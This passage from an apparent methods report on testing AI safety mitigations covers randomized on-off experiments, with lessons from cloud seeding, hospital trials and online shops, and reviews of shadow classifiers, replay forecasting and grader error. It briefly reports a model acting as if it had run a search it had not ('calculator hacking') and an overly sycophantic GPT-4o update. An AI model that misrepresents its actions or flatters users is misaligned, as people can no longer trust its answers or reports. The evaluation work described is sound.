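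Dividing the error rate this way makes the test stricter than necessary, because looks at overlapping data tend to give false alarms together. A randomization test can account for the overlap. The company decides in advance the total false-alarm rate to allow by each look, say 1% by the first and 5% by the second. At the second look, it redraws the schedule so far many times and applies the first look's stopping rule to each redraw. It then sets the second threshold so that at most 5% of redraws would have stopped the test at either look. Under the no-effect-at-all null, the counts would be the same for every schedule, and so would the thresholds, which keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%.

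Always-valid methods let the company check the results whenever it likes. In one version, the company forecasts the number of harms in each block before the block starts. It records a hit if the count is above the forecast with the filter off, or below it with the filter on. A running score starts at 1, and the company multiplies it by 1.6 after a hit and by 0.4 after a miss. If the filter does nothing, assigning blocks by a fair coin makes hits and misses equally likely. Since 1.6 and 0.4 average 1, the expected score stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, because otherwise stopping at 20 would give an expected score above 1. The company can check the score every day and stop the test when it reaches 20.

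This freedom reduces power somewhat. The score can't reach 20 in fewer than seven blocks. If it hasn't reached 20 earlier, getting there by the 16th block takes 13 hits, whereas a test planned for exactly 16 blocks requires 12. The method also works for the no-total-effect null if each block is longer than the carryover and the company scores only the block's focal periods. As with a rank test, one enormous attack has little influence on the result, but the method can't show whether total harm fell.

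Stopping early because the filter looks useless can't create a false claim that it works, although it lowers the test's power. A company can also stop after a set total number of harmful outputs, counted whether the filter is on or off. Under the null hypothesis that the filter has no effect at all, the experiment would have stopped at the same time under every schedule, so the basic test is still valid. If the rule counts only harmful outputs in off-blocks, the stopping time depends on the schedule, and the company has to apply the rule to every redrawn schedule.

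Even when the error rate is correct, an experiment that stops as soon as the filter looks good tends to overstate the reduction, because chance results in the filter's favor make an early stop more likely.

### Schedules that respond to results

A company with many regions might use early results to improve the rest of the schedule instead of ending the test. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* proposes redrawing each period's assignment until the regions with the mitigation on and those with it off are similar in features such as recent outcomes. In its simulations, this made estimates more precise when past outcomes predicted future ones.

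Every assignment depended on earlier outcomes, so the analyst can't redraw each period separately. To test a constant effect, the analyst fills in the outcome each region would have had with the mitigation in the other state, then reruns the assignment rule from the first period. Each rerun uses the outcomes that its own earlier assignments would have produced.

Carryover makes this much harder. If it lasts one period, every region has four potential outcomes in each period, and the analyst observes only one. The null hypothesis would have to include three equations to determine the other three, and the paper uses large-sample methods instead. A company that can only switch the mitigation on or off for its whole service can't use the design, because it has no second region to balance against the first.

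### The cost of leaving the filter off

If a filter is already in use, the off-blocks expose people to harm that the company could have prevented, whereas for a new filter they only continue what users already had. The company can reduce that exposure by keeping the filter on more than half the time, but the experiment then takes longer. If the filter is on with probability *q*, the number of blocks needed is proportional to 1/[*q*(1 − *q*)], so the expected number of off-blocks is proportional to 1/*q*. The table applies these formulas to the filter that cuts harm from 100 to 80 a day, with a standard deviation of 20.

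| Chance that the filter is on | Daily blocks for 80% power | Expected off-days | Extra harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 250 |
| 80% | 39 | 7.8 | 156 |
| 90% | 69 | 6.9 | 139 |

Raising the chance that the mitigation is on from 50% to 80% reduces the number of off-days needed by more than a third. Raising it further makes the experiment much longer and reduces the off-days only a little more, to no less than half the number needed at 50%.

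The extra harm is worth accepting only if the result could change what the company does. Suppose the company believes there is a 70% chance that the filter works this well and a 30% chance that it does nothing. The filter also blocks many harmless requests, so the company will drop it unless the test rejects the hypothesis of no effect. With fair odds and 25 blocks, the expected extra harm during the experiment is 70% of 250, or 175 harmful outputs. But the test fails to detect a working filter 20% of the time, and dropping a working filter would cause 7,300 extra harmful outputs over the next year.

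| Daily blocks | Expected extra harm during the experiment | Expected extra harm from dropping a working filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 175 | 1,000 | 1,175 |
| 50 | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| 75 | 525 | 20 | 545 |

Here the shortest experiment is the most harmful of the three, because the greatest danger is a wrong decision after the experiment. This comparison would change if the company planned to replace the filter within weeks, or if it would keep the filter after an inconclusive result.

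This arithmetic also gives every harmful output the same weight. If a single case of a severe harm would be unacceptable, the company should keep its protection against that harm on throughout the test and randomize only the rest of the filter.

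## Randomized on-off experiments in other fields

Since the 1960s, cloud-seeding researchers have had to plan on-off experiments around seasons, extreme days and effects that carry over from seeded to unseeded days. To seed clouds, crews release silver iodide from aircraft or ground burners so that more ice crystals form and grow into rain or snow. In Israel, researchers chose at random which days to seed. Because of their results, the country seeded clouds for 38 years, until a later experiment led it to stop.

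### Two early successes and a dispute

Benjamini, Givati and colleagues (2023), in *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment*, describe the earlier trials. Israel 1 covered 364 days from 1961 to 1967. Each day, a random draw decided whether to seed a region in the north of the country or one in the centre. The analysts estimated that seeding raised rainfall by 15% (p = 0.009). Israel 2 covered 388 days from 1969 to 1975. Its analysts compared rain in a northern target area with rain on the coast, upwind of the planes, and estimated an increase of 13% (p = 0.028).

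The two estimates rest on different statistics. For Israel 1, the analysts used the root double ratio,

√[(*N*<sub>s</sub> / *N*<sub>u</sub>) × (*C*<sub>s</sub> / *C*<sub>u</sub>)],

where *N*<sub>s</sub> and *N*<sub>u</sub> are the north's average rainfall on its seeded and unseeded days, and *C*<sub>s</sub> and *C*<sub>u</sub> are the same averages for the centre. Suppose seeding does nothing, but the days on which the draw picks the north happen to be 15% wetter everywhere. The north's ratio is then 1.15 and the centre's is 1/1.15, or 0.87. Their product is 1, which correctly shows no effect. An analyst who looked only at the north would see a 15% gain.

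Something like this may have happened in Israel 2, where crews also seeded a southern target on the north's unseeded days. Gabriel and Rosenfeld (1990), in *The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment*, found that the apparent gain in the north came with an equally strong apparent loss in the south. They could not tell whether seeding had opposite effects in the two areas or one or both results were due to chance. Rangno and Hobbs (1995), in *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments*, concluded that both trials were "lucky draws". They found no effect in Israel 2 under its original two-region design. The north looked successful by itself partly because of its coastal control stations, which the experimenters had selected after the trial began. Those stations lay in a small area with unusually little extra rain on the north's seeded days, while Lebanon, Jordan and most of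 Israel had more.

*Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations* (Levin, Halfon and Alpert, 2010) proposes that differences in weather produced the apparent effect of seeding in Israel 2. Deep low-pressure systems, whose strong winds carry rain inland, were present on 41% of seeded days but only 28% of unseeded days. The coastal control could not correct for this, because such systems change the ratio of inland to coastal rain. The paper divides the inland area's ratio of seeded-day to unseeded-day rainfall by the same ratio for the coast. This double ratio was 1.13 in the north and 1.15 for the same days in central Israel, about 100 kilometres to the south, where crews did not seed when they seeded the north. The paper also reports a ratio of 1.00 for the whole period from 1949 to 2007, but this is weaker evidence, because for most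 of those years the days were not randomized and crews tended to seed the wetter ones.

The p-value of 0.028 accounts for the chance of an uneven split of storms, but only if a single analysis was chosen in advance. The Israel 2 analysts could use one region or two, and they did not have to choose the control stations in advance.

A company can copy the critics' most useful check, which was to look for an apparent effect where the treatment could hardly have had one. If a filter screens only for weapons instructions, but fraud falls by the same share as weapons misuse on days when the filter is on, luck becomes a more likely explanation for both declines. The check is less reliable for AI than for rain, because an attacker who fails to get weapons instructions may try fraud instead, whereas seeding in the north could hardly change rainfall 100 kilometres to the south.

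### Silver iodide from the day before

The effects of cloud seeding can also carry over. *Review of Persistence Effects of Silver Iodide Cloud Seeding* (Long, 2001) describes a model by the Australian researcher Bowen in which part of each seeded period's effect extends into the next unseeded period. If 70% of the effect carries over, a true increase of 30% appears to be about 9%. Bowen recommended randomizing weeks instead of days and pausing experiments for a month or a year at a time. An experiment in Tasmania from 1964 to 1970 paused every other year, with random seeding in even-numbered years and none in odd-numbered ones.

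In Colorado, researchers measured the carryover directly and found that some hours after seeding stopped, the air still held 100 to 1,000 times the normal concentration of silver iodide particles. An analysis of this project and one in New Mexico found no effect when it compared the full seeded and unseeded periods. When the analysts dropped the first six hours of each unseeded period, as the conditional test drops the first *m* periods of a section, they found more precipitation in the seeded periods. Counting those six hours as seeded made the difference larger. These results are convincing only if the analysts chose the six-hour cutoff based on the particle measurements and not on the precipitation data.

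Long reports that *A Statistical Investigation of Persistence in the Israeli Artificial Rainfall Stimulation Experiment* (Gabriel, Avichai and Steinberg, 1967) found no carryover in Israel 1 between seasons, within seasons or from day to day. This conflicts with Bowen's finding that the measured effect in Israel shrank over time.

Long also criticizes later Australian studies that reported effects lasting up to two weeks. These studies tracked rainfall for many days after each seeded day, even if seeding happened again in that time, so an apparent effect on the tenth day could have come from a flight on the ninth. A company that tracks harm after each on-day could make the same mistake, because with a fair coin flip every midnight, only one on-day in 512 is followed by nine off-days in a row.

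The Colorado researchers chose six hours on physical grounds, using particle counter measurements, but no instrument can measure how long attackers will remember a refusal. Attackers may also respond in a way that reverses the filter's effect rather than just prolonging it.

### Israel 4 and its sealed envelopes

By the 2000s, Israel had desalination plants, and its Water Authority wanted to know whether cloud seeding was still worth the money. The Israel 4 experiment ran for seven rainy seasons, from 2013 to 2020. On each possible day, staff checked the clouds, wind, radar and aircraft. If they declared the day suitable, they then opened the next sealed envelope, which told them whether to seed. This order kept them from saving promising storms for seeding. If suitable weather first appeared late in a day, they merged that day with the next into a single 48-hour unit to give the seeding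 time to work.

The statisticians had balanced the envelopes so that, for example, 7 of every 14 single-day units were seeded. They didn't tell the staff, who could otherwise have predicted the last envelopes in each set.

Benjamini and colleagues replaced coastal rain as the control with a weather model's rainfall forecasts for the target area. The model did not account for seeding. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with actual rainfall on unseeded days, while coastal rain had a correlation of 0.65 with rainfall in the target area.

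| Target area, average per unit | Seeded | Unseeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rain | 15.77 mm | 13.27 mm | 1.19 |
| Forecast rain | 11.90 mm | 10.21 mm | 1.17 |

Seeded days had 19% more rain than unseeded days, but the weather model had predicted 17% more rain on the seeded days even without seeding. Dividing the observed ratio by the predicted ratio left an increase of 1.8%. The forecasts were too low on average, but this did not bias the estimate because it affected seeded and unseeded days alike.

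To get a p-value, the statisticians redrew the assignments 10,000 times under the same balancing rules. Duplicate envelopes had caused the staff to use four of the random assignments twice, so the units that had shared an assignment also shared one in every redraw. The statisticians kept each unit in its assigned group, including one that was assigned to seeding but on which the plane never seeded. The one-sided p-value was 0.40, and the 95% confidence interval ran from an 11% decrease to a 16% increase.

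That interval includes the 13% reported for Israel 2. The planners had wanted about 300 units for 80% power to detect a 20% increase, but got 206. With the standard error that Benjamini and colleagues report, a true increase of 13% would have had only about an even chance of producing a significant result. Israel 4 therefore doesn't show that seeding never worked. An eighth season would hardly have helped, since even a true increase of 25% would have had about a 0.3% chance of making the combined result significant. The Water Authority ended the experiment, and after weighing the small estimated gain against the cost of routine seeding, it stopped routine seeding too.

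A company could likewise keep each coin flip sealed until staff have decided whether to randomize the next day, and use a forecast of harm as the control. But attacks will probably be harder to forecast than storms, and they can be more extreme. On the single-day units in Israel 4, the median rainfall was 10 mm and a quarter of units had more than 18.7 mm, whereas an attack could raise the number of harmful outputs in a night from 100 to 5,000. A company also has to hide the balancing from its users, who could respond to the schedule, while the Israeli statisticians had to hide it only from their own staff.

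### Hospital wards that changed fluids every month

Hospitals sometimes test treatments by switching whole wards between them, a design called a cluster-crossover trial. *Balanced crystalloids versus saline in the intensive care unit* (Semler, Self and colleagues, 2017) sets out the plan for one such trial, SMART, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Five intensive care units alternated each month between saline and "balanced" fluids, which contain less chloride. The main outcome was death, new dialysis or lasting kidney damage within 30 days. The trial enrolled 15,802 adults from June 2015 to April 2017, according to *Effect of balanced crystalloids versus saline on urinary biomarkers*. *Cluster-Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* reports that balanced fluids led to fewer of these outcomes.

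A single random draw set the schedule for all those patients. It put three of the units on one sequence of months and the other two on the opposite sequence, so there were only two possible schedules, and the p-value of a randomization test couldn't go below 1/2. A sister trial, SALT-ED, had the same limitation because it alternated fluids for 16 months in one emergency department and randomized only the first month.

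SMART's planned analysis instead relied on a statistical model that adjusted for patients' characteristics and for differences between the units, and otherwise treated patients as largely independent. Semler and colleagues had some grounds for this, because they had found in the records of more than 10,000 earlier patients that people treated in the same month were only slightly more alike than others. A company couldn't safely make the same assumption, because jailbreaks spread between users, while kidney failure doesn't spread between patients.

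The designers relied mainly on short periods and frequent switches to deal with seasons and gradual changes in care. The two groups of units also followed opposite sequences, so the hospital used both fluids every month once both groups had joined. The trial could have used more randomness and kept these advantages. If a coin flip had decided which fluid came first in each pair of months, with the two groups still on opposite fluids, 22 months would have given 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, possible schedules.

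Carryover came from patients who were still in intensive care when the month ended. The units couldn't pause between fluids because patients always need them. In a pilot trial, carryover had led to patients receiving less than 125 ml of the wrong fluid on average. The main analysis counted each patient under the fluid assigned at admission, and Semler and colleagues planned two checks.

The first check drops everyone admitted in the seven days before a switch. Fewer than 10% of patients stay longer than a week, so this removes most of those who would receive both fluids. The comparison is fair because the fluid can't affect when someone arrives. The second check drops patients who actually stayed through a switch or moved between units. This is riskier because a fluid that speeds recovery changes who is still in the hospital when the month ends. Dropping every conversation that is open at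 midnight carries a similar risk.

Doctors could override the assigned fluid for a patient who needed the other one, while the rest of the unit stayed on schedule. A company could let staff block a dangerous account on an off-day without turning the filter on for everyone. Regular alternation is safer in a hospital than on an AI service, because critically ill patients can't wait for a month when the unit uses the fluid they prefer, while users of an AI service could wait for an off-day.

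### Switching thousands of products

Online shops have many more units to switch. In *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, Missault, Masoero and colleagues compared three designs on 14 days of real sales of 10,000 products. The first kept each product on or off throughout. The second randomly chose each product's setting again every day. The third, a balanced design, added the requirement that half of the products be on each day and each product be on for half of the days.

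A few products made up much of the sales, so the result under the first design depended heavily on which state the best sellers were assigned to. Under the balanced design, each best seller spent seven days in each state, so it could largely be compared with itself. The researchers drew 100 schedules for each design and added artificial effects to the sales.

| | Fixed products | Daily draws | Balanced |
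|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, no effect | 0.388 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Share of real effects missed, no carryover | 94% | 34% | 10% |

These figures come from the simple on-off comparison. When the whole effect arrived a day late, that comparison missed it 98% of the time under the balanced design. An estimate that used only products with the same setting two days in a row missed it 25% of the time.

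The researchers then ran the balanced design on a live shop, where nobody knew the true effect, and compared it with more familiar experiments. One test was of a machine-learning model meant to improve product titles. To limit competition between similar products in different states, they grouped 1.3 million products into families, such as the sizes of one shirt. They switched 17,000 families over 14 days and kept another 82,443 fixed for four weeks. In both experiments, the new titles cut revenue by an estimated 2.6%. The interval from the fixed families ran from −6.4% to +1.1%. The interval from the switched families was about half as wide, from −4.4% to −0.8%.

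In the other live test, human editors corrected machine translations of 40,581 product pages. Conversions, the share of visits that end in a purchase, rose by an estimated 2.5% (interval 1.0% to 4.1%) in a 14-day switching experiment and 1.7% (0.3% to 3.1%) in an eight-week experiment that randomized shoppers. The agreement is encouraging, but the switching analyses in both live tests assumed that carryover lasted no more than a day.

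An AI company could use accounts or business customers in place of products and give each a balanced schedule of on-days and off-days. Like other designs that randomize users, this would suit a mitigation for ordinary users better than one aimed at attackers with several accounts. Balance also makes the schedule easier to guess. In a 14-day experiment, someone who has encountered the filter on seven of the first ten days can work out that it will be off for the last four.

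A company that can switch the mitigation only for its whole service can't get this precision. Missault and colleagues calculate their standard errors from the differences between products, and a single service has no others to compare it with.

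## How mitigations on live AI systems have been measured

No AI company appears to have published an experiment in which it switched a safety mitigation on and off at random times across a live service, although cloud-seeding researchers, hospitals and online shops have published randomized on-off experiments. AI companies may have run such experiments privately, but their public evidence comes from running filters that don't block anything, replaying old conversations, randomly assigning users to have the mitigation or not, or comparing rates before and after a change.

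One obstacle is that a company would have to deliberately answer risky requests it could have refused, which Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, calls an ethics burden. Kireyev adds that businesses that reach a model only through another company's interface can't adjust its refusals, although they could still switch their own filters on and off.

### Scoring live traffic without blocking it

In shadow running, a filter scores real conversations as they happen, but its decisions don't affect users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new Anthropic filter this way on traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The filter flagged 0.05% of queries, which it would have refused if its decisions had taken effect.

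Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, for which the company had reported 0.38%. But the two figures measure different things. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 0.38% was the rise in refusals compared with an unguarded model, measured in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That rise amounts to 19 conversations and wasn't statistically significant, so the data can't rule out that the original system added no refusals.

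Cunningham and colleagues also report that their version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic. The final design's rate was 32% lower than that. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

None of these figures measures a reduction in harm. Suppose 10 of a million conversations are harmful, and two filters each flag 500 conversations. If one filter catches nine of the harmful conversations and the other catches one, both still have a flag rate of 0.05%. A company can also choose the flag rate, because it sets the score at which the filter blocks. For example, Cunningham and colleagues set the older design to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in the public WildChat dataset.

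Shadow running comes closer to measuring harm if a grader also reads the model's answers. If the grader finds 100 harmful answers in a week and the filter flagged 60 of them, turning the filter on would have blocked 60% of them if users had behaved the same way. Both counts come from the same week, so busy days can't bias the comparison between filter on and filter off. However, users in a shadow test never see the filter's refusals, so the test can't show how often refusals would lead them to reword a request or give up.

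A company could combine the two methods by letting the filter keep scoring on the off-days of an on-off experiment. Suppose it flags requests from 200 accounts on a typical off-day and from 120 on a typical on-day. The filter scores requests the same way on both kinds of day, so the difference suggests that some attackers stay away when the filter is on.

### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI uses recent conversations to forecast how often a new model will give bad replies after release. OpenAI takes a random sample of the conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader labels the replies, and the share of bad ones is the forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5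 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

A company could test a mitigation such as a new system prompt by generating every reply twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Seasonality doesn't affect the comparison because both versions answer the same messages, and neither version can influence the other's results because each reply starts from the same recorded history.

The recorded history is also the method's weakness, because the model wrote its earlier replies without the mitigation. Each replayed reply therefore shows what happens just after the mitigation is switched on, which is a mixed history in the conditional test. For the earlier example of a filter that users get around within a day, a replay would show the 60% reduction on the first day but not its later disappearance.

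Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened after release. When the real rate of a bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the replay had the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. Across all the categories they tracked, the replay forecasts had the right direction 84% of the time.

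The replay was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

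Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the live service. To separate these from changes in what users wrote, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer two sets of messages, one from conversations with the previous model and one from conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates for the two sets differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most, so ordinary users didn't change their behaviour enough to invalidate the forecasts. This is only weak evidence that forecasts would hold up for a filter, because someone whose attack has just failed has much more reason to change their approach than someone chatting with a slightly better model.

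Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and used the results to forecast how often misaligned behaviours occurred in OpenAI's private traffic. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

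An error by a factor of 11 is much larger than the effect of a filter that removes a fifth of harm. But a comparison of harm rates with the filter on and off would be less affected, because errors that change both rates by the same proportion cancel in their ratio.

A company should also avoid replaying only its worst cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes testing new safeguards by replaying sessions that had already gone wrong. Some of those sessions would probably have gone better the second time even without the safeguards.

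### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev used public logs of 15 chat models, rather than an experiment, to estimate how users react to refusals. A chat model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request from one person and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev looked for such cases in the logs and checked whether each user sent another message.

The logs held enough data for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of these, which involved GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was 8 points in the opposite direction, with an interval from −6 to 22. Kireyev attributes this estimate to persistent users who retried the refused request.

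A replay would miss both reactions. Kireyev's outcome is only an indirect measure of harm, because a user who drops one conversation may open another and succeed there. The method also assumes that chance alone determines which requests are refused, once the analysis has accounted for their content and riskiness. If polite users get fewer refusals and are also more patient, the estimate is biased. A company that assigns the mitigation at random doesn't need this assumption.

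### Trials that randomize users

Airbnb ran a randomized trial when it replaced its customer-support assistant. The old system used one model to choose what to do and write the reply, and the new one splits these jobs between two models. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,328 users of the old system and 1,346 users of the new one.

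The share of replies that offered to connect the user with a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share that sent the user to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. The rate at which people reached a human agent barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. Airbnb had already seen the same fall in these replies when it replayed live requests through both systems, so the replay correctly predicted the live result. The share of such replies is easy to predict from a replay because it depends mostly on what the assistant writes and only a little on how users respond.

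The safety figures come from the replay, not the trial. Automated classifiers found risky content about cancellations and refunds in 7.6% of the old system's replies and 8.4% of the new system's. False promises appeared in 1.2% of replies from each. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Zhao and colleagues describe the results as monitoring evidence, not proof that the systems are equally safe.

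The live trial was far too small to detect rare harms. The new system handled 4,155 turns of conversation over four days. If one turn in 100,000 were harmful, the expected number of harmful turns would be 0.04.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early live A/B tests that measured a safety outcome, sycophancy, which is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy was 69% less common with the new model than with the latest version of GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. In an offline test on a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, or 64%, which roughly agrees with the live results. The card calls the live figures preliminary and gives no sample sizes or error margins for them. The live tests also compared two whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of the training against sycophancy.

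Randomization doesn't help if the company measures the wrong outcome. In 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small share of users and later wrote that those users seemed to like it. The test didn't measure sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update after releasing it because the model had become too sycophantic.

Asking users about a mitigation is a poor substitute for measuring its effects on them. In a two-week field study, *Safety Nudges* (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that warned them about worrying replies. Nearly all said it made them more aware of possible harms, but the measured changes in their trust and behaviour were more mixed.

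### Percentages from before and after

The largest public claims don't come from randomized tests. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT had reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also gives results from deliberately difficult test conversations. The middle column below shows the test scores for good replies converted into reductions in bad ones.

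| Topic | Fall in live traffic | Fall in difficult tests, automated grader | Fall in difficult tests, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. All nine figures show an improvement, which is evidence that it is real, but they vary too much for any one of them to be taken as the size of the reduction in harm.

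The live figures are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed between the two measurements. The earlier version dated from August 15, so students in many countries went back to school in that time. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

Williams and colleagues found in OpenAI's data that the rate of a typical bad behaviour varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from updates OpenAI made to the model. Such drift could explain a good part of a 65% fall, though perhaps not all of it, because a fall that large is nearly a threefold change.

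A percentage reduction is also hard to interpret without a starting rate. According to OpenAI, about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thinking. If 10% of the replies to those messages were inadequate before the change, a 65% reduction would prevent about 32 inadequate replies per million messages, compared with about three if 1% were inadequate. The announcement doesn't give the earlier share of inadequate replies in live traffic.

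OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) is even harder to interpret. It reports that safe replies improved by 16% to 52% in tests that imitate high-risk situations. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut unsafe replies by three quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by an eighth.

The May update would also be hard to test by switching it on and off, because it lets ChatGPT keep short notes about safety concerns for a limited time and use them in later conversations. Like other stored memory, these notes would carry the update's effects into off-days unless the company made the model ignore them on those days.

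### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Rare harms require a huge amount of grading. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a company that grades a million conversations a day will have about ten harmful ones to find. Suppose a filter halves that number, the grader makes no mistakes, and harmful conversations occur independently. The earlier formula then gives about eight daily blocks for 80% power. (Clustering by user would raise this number.)

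Now suppose the grader wrongly labels one harmless conversation in a thousand as harmful.

| Conversations per day | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and labelled harmful | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless, but labelled harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total labelled harmful | 1,010 | 1,005 |

The filter still halves the harm, but the measured count falls by only 0.5% because 99% of the labels are false alarms. The same formula now gives about 1,000 daily blocks, or nearly three years. OpenAI describes the same problem by comparing its detection system to a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

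If people reviewed the thousand or so conversations flagged each day and removed every false alarm, the experiment would again need only eight blocks.

Grading a small sample doesn't work for harms as rare as one in 100,000 conversations. If the company graded 10,000 conversations a day, it would see one harmful conversation every ten days on average. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behaviour must occur in about three in 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

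### When the mitigation changes the grader's errors

A low p-value from a randomization test on a grader's labels is evidence that the mitigation changed the labels. It is also evidence about harm only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes with the mitigation on and off, which may not be true if the mitigation changes how the model writes.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-source safety graders on 100 model outputs, half of them harmful. Another model then rewrote the outputs as a list, a news report or a story without changing their content. Human labels barely changed, but one grader missed 12% of the harmful outputs in their original form and 36% in story form. Another grader missed slightly fewer in story form. The test was small and newer graders may do better, but a company can't assume that its own grader ignores style.

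Suppose a system prompt makes the model's answers read more like stories but doesn't reduce harm, so the service produces 100 harmful outputs a day with or without it. If the company uses the first of those graders, it finds 88 of the 100 on days without the prompt and 64 on days with it, an apparent reduction of 27%. A longer experiment would only make the company more confident in this false result.

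Grading errors can also hide a real benefit. *SARSteer* (2025) describes a method for making audio models refuse harmful requests. People checked 500 of the automated grader's labels and found 43 outputs wrongly labeled unsafe and three wrongly labeled safe. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. A mitigation that produces more refusals of this kind would increase the number of outputs wrongly labeled unsafe on the days it is switched on.

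The reliability of language models as graders also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that they are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A company that counts both kinds together may mostly measure explicit harm. Graders are even less reliable when someone is trying to make a model misbehave. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against 6,442 human-verified labels from tests of such attacks and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance.

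An output filter that blocks whole answers doesn't change the style of the rest, but it can miss the same harmful outputs that the grader misses. Suppose there are 100 harmful outputs a day and the grader can recognize 80. The filter, built from a similar model, blocks 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The graded count falls from 80 to 20, or 75%, while the true count falls from 100 to 40, or 60%. If the filter blocked all 80, the graded count would fall to zero while 20 harmful outputs still got through every day. Using a grader from a different developer may reduce this overlap.

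### Correcting the labels

If a company knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the count. Let *d* be the share of harmful outputs that the grader detects, *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all outputs that it labels harmful. The true share of harmful outputs is then

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with the error rates estimated from outputs that people have also labelled. In an on-off experiment, the company needs separate error rates for the on and off states. In the storytelling example, the grader detects 88% of harmful outputs on off-days and 64% on on-days. Dividing each count by its own detection rate gives the correct count of 100 for both states, but dividing both by 88% would leave the false 27% reduction in place. *Transport-Safe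 Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns more generally that a single correction can be invalid when error rates differ between cases.

When harms are very rare, the formula fails even if the estimated error rates are nearly right. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a grader detects every harmful conversation but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It labels 0.101% of conversations harmful. If the company estimates the false alarm rate as 0.102%, the corrected number of harmful conversations is minus ten per million. People would have to label about ten million harmless conversations to reduce the standard error of the estimated false alarm rate to 0.001%, which equals the rate of harm. Reviewing every flagged conversation takes much less work.

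Human reviewers also make mistakes. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a company that calibrates a grader against imperfect human labels learns how often the grader agrees with people, which may differ from how often the grader is right.

### Blinding, audits and what reached the user

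Reviewers who know that the filter was on may expect less harm and find less. The people who checked the labels for *SARSteer* couldn't see which model had written an output, whether the defence was on, or what the automated grader had decided. A company can do the same by removing dates and settings and having people review outputs from on-days and off-days together in random order. An automated grader should get the same stripped text, and the company should use one version of the grader throughout or regrade everything after a change. Even then, a distinctive writing style can reveal whether the filter was on.

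An audit also has to look for harmful outputs that the grader missed. Random sampling works badly for this. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful overall, fewer than one in ten random samples of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain a harmful one. The company can instead concentrate on conversations that the grader scored just below the threshold for flagging. It can also use the method of Eiras and colleagues by taking outputs that people have already judged harmful, rewriting them in the style that the mitigation produces, and checking how many the grader still catches.

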